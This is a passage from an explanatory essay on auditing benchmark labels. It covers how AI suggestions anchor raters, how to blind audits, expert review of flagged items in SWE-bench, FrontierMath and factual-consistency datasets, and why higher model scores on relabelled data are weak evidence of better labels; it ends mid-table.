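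The unaided workers weren't necessarily right, though. The unaided majority applied one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts, compared with 19 when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions. With 20 themes to keep in mind, the unaided workers may have missed some genuine cases that the suggestions pointed out. Workers who saw the suggestions may also have approved some loose matches. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent correct answers, so they couldn't tell the genuine cases from the loose matches.

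Experts are also susceptible to a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label the topics in eight interviews. They used a Latin-square design, which rotates the experts and interviews through the conditions so that an easy interview or a fast expert doesn't distort the comparison. The experts' mean kappa with the model was 0.439 without its suggestions and 0.715 with them. Suggestions also increased the experts' speed by 133.5%, whereas Schroeder's crowd workers were no faster with them. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

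*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025) reports a milder effect. Eighteen people marked when events began and ended in surveillance-style videos and labelled what was happening. Each did five videos with a model's suggestions and five without. The suggestions made annotators 23% faster and more consistent with one another, but barely reduced the variety of labels they chose. The suggestions seem to have mostly standardised the timings. This was a small pilot, and Gutiérrez and colleagues do not rule out a subtler influence on the labels.

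Finding out whether people accept *wrong* suggestions requires items with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors that broke a definition in the instructions.

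That last kind is the most worrying for a label audit, where the question is often whether a plausible label fits the benchmark's rule. But anchoring may explain only part of the 31%, because every participant saw a suggestion and there was no unaided group for comparison. Many participants hadn't understood the rules. On one table, only 21% accepted the suggested figure, which was correct for a technical reason that few people would know.

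Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to correct any figure they rejected. Those participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Every answer on an audit form should therefore take the same effort. If "neither fits" opens a text box and the other answers don't, raters will use it less. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors, which matters if a team recruits raters from its own AI lab.

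Raters who can see a label are more likely to correct it when the mistake is obvious. The student annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected 101 posts that a model had wrongly labelled as supportive. Many of the model's errors were probably due to a misleading keyword. Wrong revised labels from a capable 2026 model are likely to be more plausible, so raters will find them harder to reject.

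### Partly exposed and fully blinded raters

Raters sometimes learn something about the labels, such as how often each category occurs, without seeing the labels themselves. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes two raters who had seen different amounts of information about the original ratings. Chatbots had written 366 short entries about Renze's life, and a language model had compared the central scene of each with her records and rated it verified, weak (a real setting with an invented scene), unverified or contradicted. The two raters, also language models, later re-rated 60 entries each. One had already seen the overall counts and the original ratings of two entries outside its sample, while the other had seen none of the ratings.

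| | Partly exposed rater | Fully blinded rater |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the original ratings | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.387 | 0.573 |
| Entries in the sample originally rated weak | 35 | 38 |
| Of those, entries this rater also called weak | 20 | 38 |
| All entries this rater called weak | 26 | 49 |

The blinded rater agreed with the original auditor more than the unblinded rater did, which is the opposite of what anchoring would produce, and Renze concludes that exposure did not inflate agreement. But each condition had only one rater, and the two raters judged different random samples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of blinding from other differences between them. For example, the blinded rater called almost everything weak, as the original auditor often had, while the other rater changed many of the auditor's "weak" labels to "unverified". Renze traces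 most of the disagreement to the rubric, which never defines a "setting".

The exposure was also slight, because knowing the total number of weak entries doesn't reveal how the auditor rated any particular one. To measure the effect of exposure, a team would have to randomly assign several raters to see or not see the existing labels on the same items. For a dialogue audit, those raters should be people, because language models may respond to exposure differently.

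### How raters work out the source

Even when nobody tells raters which label is new, they may recognize it by its style. Suppose the original labels in Tom's benchmark are single words and the model writes "Sadness, masked by politeness". A rater will soon notice that one label in every pair is longer. The *Friends* audit may have had this problem. Labels that are only emotion names can also reveal their source. If the model mostly replaced "neutral" with stronger emotions, raters will see "neutral" in pair after pair and may guess that it is the old label.

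If every pair is shown in the same order, a rater who recognises which source is which in one pair then knows it for all the others. Randomising the order separately for each turn prevents this.

Instructions can favour one set of labels even when the sources are well hidden. If the relabellers tell raters to look for the feeling beneath the words, raters will choose sadness for Tom's turn. Raters need the benchmark's own rule, and if it needs clarifying, someone who hasn't seen the label changes should write the clarification.

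When a study changes both the blinding and the instructions, its result is hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators who could not see an automated judge's output agreed with only 45.6% of its positive verdicts, a very different result from that of an earlier study with reconciled labels. But the annotators had brief instructions while the judge had a detailed rubric with examples, so the blinding may not explain the difference. The annotators also often disagreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.135 on the 30 items with two or more raters).

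Raters who helped make the new labels may remember them, as may have happened when the physicians audited their own benchmark. Renze discarded 180 ratings because the AI agent that produced them had also generated the entries and had the key to their sources. An independent blinded rater matched the discarded ratings on 74.4% of entries, with a kappa of 0.383. The discarded ratings may have been biased, and there was no good way to rule that out, but the disagreement doesn't prove it because raters often disagreed under this rubric anyway.

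Knowing the early results can also influence raters. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. They labelled a second batch after the team had analysed the first, so the team compared the two batches. One annotator's share of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, but one of the main differences under study did not detectably change. The items were in random order, so a general shift in strictness would affect all groups of papers alike. In a label audit, random order does not protect against raters increasingly preferring the revised labels, so it is safer to collect all the votes before analysing any.

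### Building the blinding into the file

Giving raters a file that doesn't contain the source is much more reliable than asking them to ignore it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) used such a file in an ablation study, which tests what a part of a model does by removing it. In 25 cases, an Italian language model had repeated a falsehood from the prompt. For each case, the study removed the internal signal associated with the false word and, separately, a random signal of the same size as a control. Two people then judged whether each of the 50 new answers corrected the falsehood. The answers were in random order, and the file didn't show which signal had been removed.

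Davide and Collovà blinded the external annotator by leaving the condition and the verdict of an automatic check off the form, rather than relying on an instruction. Agreement between the annotators (kappa) was 0.68 on whether an answer was corrected and 0.54 on the full five-level scale. Their agreed labels included 11 corrections for the targeted removal and none for the control.

Even without source names in the file, the answers contained a clue to their source. The targeted removal changed 22 of its 25 answers, while the control changed only 7 of its 25. An annotator who knew the design could have assumed that every changed answer came from the targeted removal and every unchanged one from the control, and would have been right on 40 of the 50. This probably did little harm, because an unchanged wrong answer is wrong whatever its source.

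For a label audit, the same approach involves a few steps:

1. Convert both sets of labels to the same list of names, with the same spelling and capitals, and remove any explanations.
2. Give every turn a new random number, and randomise the order of turns and of the two labels.
3. Export only the dialogue, the labels and the answer boxes to a new file. Hidden columns, comments and file names can all reveal the source.
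4. Leave the key with somebody who won't rate any turns or answer raters' questions.
5. Recruit raters from outside the project, and don't tell them which result the team hopes for.

Before the audit starts, the team can show a few other people the pairs of labels without the dialogues and ask which label in each pair is new. If they are right clearly more than half the time, the format or the choice of labels reveals the source. The team may still be able to fix the format.

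After the audit, the team should ask the raters to guess which label in each pair was the revised one. These guesses are hard to interpret, because a rater may assume that the better label is the revised one. In Tom's audit, the revised label won 96 of the 127 turns that had a winner. A rater who made the same choices and always guessed that the winner was the revised label would be right on 76% of those turns without recognising any label's source.

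Auditors can solve this by calculating the share of correct guesses separately for turns where the rater preferred the revised label and turns where they preferred the original, then averaging the two shares. The rater above would be right on 100% of the first group and 0% of the second, which averages to 50%, the same as chance. If the average is well above 50%, the rater probably had a clue other than their own preference.

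Dropping every turn on which the rater guessed correctly would not repair the audit. For this rater, it would delete all 96 votes for the revised label and keep all 31 for the original. If the guesses reveal a leak, the team needs to fix the file and have new raters judge the turns.

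## Expert review of answers flagged as wrong

Some answers take an expert hours to check, so many teams use a model or program to flag suspicious items and have experts examine only those. The experts usually get evidence that ordinary raters don't, such as a source document, a worked solution or the failed attempts of several models. They then keep the benchmark's answer, correct it or remove the item.

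Blinding is harder when experts review flagged answers. An expert can label Tom's turn without seeing "joy" or "sadness", but has to read a test to check whether it is faulty. Unless the team mixes in unflagged items, the experts also know that every item was flagged. The number of errors they confirm is only a minimum for the whole benchmark, because flagging misses some errors, as it did on ImageNet.

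### Disputed labels in four datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tried this on four datasets from TRUE, a collection of texts labelled either "consistent" or "inconsistent" with the facts in a source passage. The texts are summaries, dialogue replies, claims based on Wikipedia, and paraphrases.

The team drew 160 items from each dataset. Two language models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, judged every item under four differently worded prompts. The team averaged the probabilities from these eight runs and sent an item to the experts if the more probable label differed from the original one. In one such item, the passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" had originally been labelled inconsistent. The models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts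 also judged the reply consistent.

The experts were two of the paper's co-authors. They judged the disputed items separately, in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and then discussed the items they disagreed on. The blinding was good, because knowing that an item was disputed didn't reveal which label came from the models. But the experts had a stake in a paper about how well models find errors, so the result would have been more convincing if outsiders had done the review.

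These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Dataset | Disputed items, out of 160 | Original label wrong | Original label upheld | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 36 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue replies) | 55 | 34 | 21 | 62% |
| VitaminC (claims) | 28 | 13 | 15 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 26 | 28% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 98 | 46% |

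The experts found errors in 13% of the 640 labels, ranging from 6% in PAWS to 21% in BEGIN. Allowing for the size of the samples, Nahum and colleagues estimate that at least 3.0% of all PAWS labels and 15.8% of all BEGIN labels are wrong. These bounds do not account for mistakes by the experts.

With only two possible labels, either the original label or the models' answer had to be right in each dispute. Accepting the models' answer every time would have corrected 84 labels and introduced 98 errors, making the data slightly worse overall. It would have improved only BEGIN. In the disputes where the models gave their answer a probability above 95%, more than two-thirds of the original labels were wrong. A team with little expert time could start with those items, but it would miss the errors about which the models were less sure.

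The final labels also favour the models that flagged the answers. Every correction replaced the original label with the models' joint answer, so the corrections could only raise that answer's score. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% on the original labels to 83% on the corrected ones. Most of the corrections may well be right, but a model that did not help choose the disputed items would provide a fairer test.

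### Experts and crowd workers

The two experts reviewed 222 items, somewhat more than the 182 in the table. Before discussion, they agreed on 75.7% of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.486. Afterwards they agreed on 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.851, which measures only how well they reconciled their answers. About 15 items remained unsettled.

In 69.3% of the changes, an expert moved from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues explain that one expert had often found an inconsistency that the other had missed. A vote for "consistent" may only mean that the expert didn't notice anything wrong. When reviewers are searching for a flaw that is easy to overlook, a lone objection deserves more weight than a majority vote would give it.

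The team also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 100 items from each dataset, with three workers per item. It rejected 49.2% of the submissions, often because the worker had pasted text from the item instead of writing an explanation. The accepted answers were still poor. Pairs of workers agreed 60.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.074 overall and −0.004 on the disputed items. The majority called 75.8% of items consistent, although only about 37% were consistent according to the original labels. Even among items that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

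Workers like these would have been almost useless for reviewing the flagged labels. But they came from the cheaper end of crowd work. They needed at least 50 approved tasks to qualify, had no special training, and spent an average of about three minutes on each accepted answer. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that trained workers may do better, and the workers who judged many items were more accurate. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well crowd workers would do after passing a test on the benchmark's rules.

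The paper also describes GPT-4 and PaLM2 as approaching the experts' level of agreement, with kappas of 0.706 and 0.750 over all the items. Those figures measure each model's agreement with itself across four prompts, which is closer to one rater's consistency than to agreement between raters. Four different models had a kappa of 0.389 on the disputed items, lower than the experts' 0.486 before discussion.

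### SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks use tests instead of labels to check answers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a code-sharing site. A model edits a project's code to address one of these, and passes if the new code passes tests the model hasn't seen. The programmers who made the original change wrote most of these tests to check their own solution, so a test may reject a different but equally good solution or accept an incomplete one.

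OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of these tasks by 93 software developers, who had each passed a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. The developers screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random, whereas the audits that followed began with tasks already suspected of being faulty. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description left out necessary information, and again on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem.

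The review removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one developer found a serious fault in the description of 38.3% of the tasks reviewed and in the tests of 61.1%, and many tasks had both kinds of fault. OpenAI then chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained.

At least one developer objected to 68.3% of the tasks, but the share that was unusable could be much smaller. If the developers had objected independently, each would have needed to object to only 32% of the tasks for the filter to remove 68.3% (1 − 0.68³). Requiring two objections would then have removed 24%. Real objections probably coincide more often, so the actual figure for two objections should be higher. OpenAI published every rating, so anyone can calculate it. OpenAI calls the filter "likely to be overzealous" and accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the rest.

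The filter also changed the mix of tasks. About 22% of the 1,699 screened tasks, or roughly 377, would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 remained. That is about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Long tasks may be harder to describe properly, but they also give three reviewers more to object to.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI looked again. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

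| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 82 | 59.4% |

In one task from the first group, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description does not include that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails immediately. In a task from the second group, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

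The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so they are overrepresented in that sample. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (16.4%) are faulty, whereas applying the 59.4% rate to all of them would give 297. The audit doesn't show that the other 362 tasks are sound. They would include most of the tasks with overly lenient tests, because those tests let a model pass. A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it.

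This memorisation was the other reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would not have solved the memorisation problem.

All 82 tasks had survived a review in which a serious objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. The developers who reviewed them in 2024 may have overlooked the faults, since it is hard to foresee every valid solution that a test might reject until somebody writes one and it fails. Or they may have noticed the faults and rated them as minor, in which case the later engineers were stricter. Comparing the two sets of ratings task by task would settle this, but outsiders can't do that. OpenAI published its 2026 findings without the labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra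 (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents repeatedly inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

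| | Tasks | Share of all 731 | Share of the 286 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% | 100% |
| Judged broken by the engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 87% |
| Judged broken in the agent-assisted review | 200 | 27.4% | 70% |

OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That figure lies between the results of the two reviews, and it counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them. The company does not mention mixing any unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones. Including fifty would have shown how often engineers call a task broken when no program has flagged it.

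The engineers were blinded only while they formed a first judgement from the description, the tests and the original solution. They could then read the pipeline's analysis and a record of the models' attempts before choosing their labels. This order is sensible for catching faults, because a failed attempt may reveal one that nobody would find by reading the tests. But the 34.1% comes from labels chosen after the engineers could read the analysis, which probably contained arguments for a fault in every task on the list. If OpenAI had recorded the first judgements and reported how many changed, readers could tell how much the analysis influenced the result.

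The two reviews also sorted the faults into four categories: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers' choices overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether a task was broken. The engineers often chose more than one category, which made overlap by chance more likely. Someone picking two of the four at random would include any given category half the time.

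OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with the engineers' total, which leaves out 37 of the 286 tasks, unless "flagged" here means the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review had called broken. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the five engineers had to call a task broken for it to count. As with the February audit, it hasn't published the labels that would let others work this out.

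A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks unbroken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Some of those passes are probably undeserved. The engineers named low test coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, and such tests let incomplete solutions through. Strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them, so we can't tell from the share of broken tasks whether the published scores are too high or too low.

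### FrontierMath

Mathematical answers should be easier to settle, but an error can go unnoticed for a long time if few people can solve the problem. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems published by the research group Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and other experts reviewed each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

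In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were valid, but waited for a full human review before changing any scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

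| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The review found errors in 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Reviewers could repair 92% of these, which fits the description in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of "small but critical errors". A single slip in the calculation can make a question useless when its final answer is one large number. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that all models scored higher on the new version and that their ranking stayed similar.

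The 2024 subsample was random, so Epoch AI's choice of problems can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Most likely, the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If the true error rate was already 42% and the reviewers raised no false alarms, they missed about 88% of the errors (1 − 0.05/0.42). This figure is rough because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the newer problems may have contained more errors. Still, a typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently can easily accept the author's mistake.

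Epoch AI doesn't say in its notices how many people reviewed each problem or whether they saw the AI's objection first. This omission matters less than it would for emotion labels, because a mathematician who finds a missing case can write out the corrected argument and a colleague can check it line by line, regardless of how many others voted for the old answer.

### One objection, a majority or an adjudicator

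When the evidence is inconclusive, the team needs a rule for combining the experts' votes, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the choice of experts. Suppose three experts review 200 flagged labels, 80 wrong and 120 correct. Each expert spots a wrong label 70% of the time and mistakenly rejects a correct one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

If one objection is enough to reject a label, a wrong label is kept only when all three experts miss the error (0.3³ = 2.7%), and a correct label only when all three accept it (0.9³ = 72.9%). The results for the other rules are calculated the same way. In the last row, an adjudicator decides the labels the experts disagree on. Because the adjudicator can read the experts' reasons and take more time, they spot 90% of the wrong labels and reject only 5% of the correct ones.

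| A label counts as wrong if | Wrong labels caught, of 80 | Wrong labels missed | Correct labels rejected, of 120 | Reported error rate (true rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one expert objects | 78 | 2 | 33 | 55% |
| at least two object | 63 | 17 | 3 | 33% |
| all three object | 27 | 53 | 0 | 14% |
| all three object, or they split and the adjudicator objects | 73 | 7 | 2 | 37% |

The same experts could report that 14% or 55% of the same labels are wrong, depending on the rule used to combine their votes. Nahum and colleagues applied two of these rules to their crowd workers' votes. By majority vote, 24.2% of the items were inconsistent. When one vote for "inconsistent" was enough, the share rose to 63.6%, very close to the share in the original labels. But at least 37.9% of the items that still passed as consistent were inconsistent, so the similar totals didn't mean that the rule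 had found the right items.

Adjudication does best in the table only because the adjudicator is more accurate than the other experts. An adjudicator who was right as often as they were, and whose mistakes were independent of theirs, would on average produce the same results as a majority vote. A team therefore gains very little by asking a fourth colleague to take a quick look. The adjudicator would also have to judge about 83 of the 200 labels. None of these rules helps much with an error that all the experts overlook for the same reason.

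Under the rule of one objection, a larger panel rejects more correct labels. Five experts instead of three would reject 49 of the 120 correct labels under this rule, but only about one by majority vote. The 68.3% that OpenAI removed in 2024, using one objection out of three, is therefore hard to compare with the share that five or six engineers found later. To avoid rejecting correct labels, the audit of February 2026 had a second team check each objection. Six experts like those in the example would catch almost every wrong label but reject 56 of the correct ones. A second team as good as the adjudicator would reduce the 56 to about 3 and still confirm 72 of the 80 wrong labels.

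A team that is building a new benchmark from a large supply of items can drop an item after one objection. Losing a good item does little harm, as long as the rule doesn't remove too many of the difficult ones. A team that wants to estimate an error rate should use a majority or a good adjudicator, because counting every single objection inflates the estimate. Changing a label calls for the most caution, since a mistaken change puts a new error into the benchmark. It helps to require a written reason for the change that somebody else can check. For example, an engineer who writes a correct solution and shows that the tests reject it has proved that the tests are faulty, even if four colleagues saw nothing wrong.

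An objection to an emotion label rarely comes with that sort of proof. If one of three experts hears surprise in Tom's "Oh", the other two haven't necessarily overlooked anything. Many labels in *MELD* were decided by two votes to one, so a rule that dropped every turn with one dissenting vote would remove most of the corpus and leave mainly the turns whose emotion is obvious without an expert.

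## Whether model results can show that labels improved

Human raters and experts are expensive, but a team that has relabelled a benchmark can get model results within hours. It may find that strong models agree with the new labels, that scores rise on the corrected set, or that a classifier trained on the new labels does better. Better labels would produce all of these results, but several other causes can produce them too.

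### Models that agree on a different answer

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and its labels are the answer keys. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance released a preprint in which twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered 5,406 of the questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve chose the same answer on 69 questions where that answer differed from the key. One of them asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The key's answer is that both fall, while all the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

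Yue and Vance resolved 63 of the 69 disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of them. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. Even if the key is right in all six unresolved disputes, it was wrong in 91% of the 69. The best evidence comes from the 34 errors that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 themselves, among questions they had chosen because the models' shared answer differed from the key.

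This is a far better record than GPT-4 and PaLM2 had on the factual-consistency datasets, where their joint answer was right in only 46% of disputes. Agreement among twelve models is stronger evidence than an average over two, and the correct answer to an exam question is more definite than most dialogue labels.

However, the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions, so this check would have missed the other 51 (60%). Some models may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, and others may have seen the question and its wrong answer in training. A team therefore can't conclude that a label is right just because some models accept it. Correcting only the keys that all twelve models reject also can't change the models' ranking, since each gains the same 61 marks, or 1.1 percentage points.

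Models can also make the same errors. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored short answers and all made the same error in 89 cases, more than half of each model's errors. These count as model errors because the study treats the reference scores as correct. Yue and Vance also found every model disagreeing with the label, and could call this a label error only because someone had checked.

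Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a further model as the checker. They had given twelve models 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of these, and on 94 of the 107 at least eight models agreed on one answer other than the key. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged 612 answer keys without seeing the other models' answers:

| Questions | Keys judged | Keys that Claude doubted |
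|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| Answered differently by the four leading models | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| Solved by all twelve models (controls) | 60 | 0 |

Claude raised no false alarms on the 60 controls, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. But even the weakest model had given the keyed answer to these questions, so Claude would probably have given it too. A checker that rejected every key that differed from its own answer would produce much the same table. Useful controls would be hard questions that models tend to get wrong and whose keys doctors have confirmed.

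Hiding the other models' answers stopped Claude from copying them, but Claude may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. One disputed question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The answer key says "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". A doctor who read the study behind the question could probably settle this quickly, but Nananukul and Kejriwal did not have a clinician judge the disputed keys. They describe the 107 questions as needing review, which seems right. Removing all 125 questions with doubted keys did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

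### Higher scores on the corrected set

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, revised parts of two benchmarks in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Two reviewers with training in logic found wrong formulas in 42.5% of 275 FOLIO items and 42% of 100 MALLS items. After they had corrected these, the scores of three models rose by 11 to 23 percentage points:

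| | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

It is tempting to treat such a rise as proof that the labels improved. When the questions stay the same and only the labels change, the rise is:

rise in score = share of labels changed × (share of changed items where the model gives the new label − share where it gives the old one)

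The formula doesn't depend on which label is correct. Suppose a model changed 600 of the 5,000 labels in Tom's benchmark, and the team behind the benchmark then tests a closely related model. If that second model gives the revised label on 80% of the changed turns and the original on 10%, its score will rise by 0.12 × 0.70, or 8.4 points, whether the relabelling fixed 600 errors or introduced them.

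Labels that a model writes seem to drift towards that model's habits. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), models had to name the word that fits a definition, and Llama 3.1 70B rebuilt the lists of acceptable answers for 299 English items. The new list was identical to the old one for 61% of items, and for another 28% it added answers without removing any. Under the new lists, a model's most common answer counted as correct on 9% to 28% of the items it had originally failed. Many of the added answers may be good synonyms, but the figure was highest for the Llama family because its models tend to phrase things the same way.

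People corrected FOLIO and MALLS, so this sort of drift is less likely there. Some of the faults are also indisputable, since 29 of FOLIO's 117 wrong formulas had syntax errors such as mismatched parentheses.

The size of the gain is still a poor measure of how much the labels improved, because Brunello and colleagues also corrected the list of allowed symbols in each model's instructions. For example, they split `WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents` into two simpler symbols. The new version may therefore be easier as well as more accurate.

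Wrong labels can also raise a model's score. Gemma matched 66% of the original MALLS formulas, although the reviewers considered only 58% of them correct, so it must have reproduced some of the mistakes. GPT-4 generated MALLS, and other language models may well make similar mistakes. Correcting such labels would lower the models' scores if nothing else changed, because their mistakes would no longer match.

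FOLIO allows a better check than the scores because each item records whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and the program Z3 can work this out from the formulas. With the original formulas, Z3's result differed from the recorded answer 18% of the time. The reviewers corrected the formulas and 17 of the recorded answers, then used Z3 to check that the formulas and answers agreed. A formula rewritten only to suit a model would often fail this check. The check can still miss a formula that misrepresents the English but leads to the expected answer.

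### Better classifiers from the new labels

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, report large gains from training on revised labels. They collected spoken dialogues in which the second speaker was either a person or a machine. Graduate students rated that speaker on 18 qualities, such as rhythm and the use of "um", from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). Three experts then revised 29% of the ratings, typically by about two points. The team trained a classifier on the ratings before and after this revision and tested how often it could tell people from machines. The 95% intervals in brackets allow only for the number of dialogues:

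| Test set | Dialogues | Trained on original ratings | Trained on revised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own test set | 430 | 87.9% (84.5–90.7%) | 96.0% (93.8–97.5%) |
| CosyVoice2 (synthetic voices) | 64 | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| Fisher (noisy telephone calls) | 64 | 62.5% | 98.4% |
| MultiDialog (clean recordings) | 64 | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| The three outside sets together | 192 | 82.3% (76.3–87.0%) | 97.4% (94.0–98.9%) |

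Records show whether a speaker was a machine, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the labels. This makes it much better than scoring a model against labels that the model helped to write.

The experts knew which speakers were machines when they revised the ratings. An expert who knows that a voice is synthetic has a reason to lower a generous score for rhythm. The revised scores would partly reflect that knowledge, and a classifier trained on them would get better at spotting machines even if the scores described rhythm less accurately than before. The gain shows that the ratings became more useful for this task. To find out whether they also became more accurate, the team could have had other experts revise the same ratings without knowing which speakers were machines.

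The gain on the outside sets is also uneven. Telephone calls from Fisher made up 23 of the 29 additional dialogues that the classifier got right.

Li and colleagues don't report how much the results of this comparison varied over repeated training runs. In another of the paper's experiments, accuracy over five runs had a standard error of only 0.2 points, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain a gain of 8 points. The choice of settings might explain some of it. The team searched 120,000 combinations and used the best one throughout. With other settings, a classifier of the same design averaged 91.1% on the study's own test set, about 5 points below the tuned one. If the team tuned the settings on the revised ratings, the classifier trained on the original ratings was at a disadvantage.

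Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, found no consistent benefit from retraining on revised emotion labels. A language model reviewed suspicious training items from three datasets, and the researchers changed the labels it objected to. They trained a classifier three times on each version, using different random seeds, and left the test labels alone. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and counts every emotion equally. The intervals treat the three runs as a sample of possible runs:

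| | BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | XED |
|---|---|---|---|
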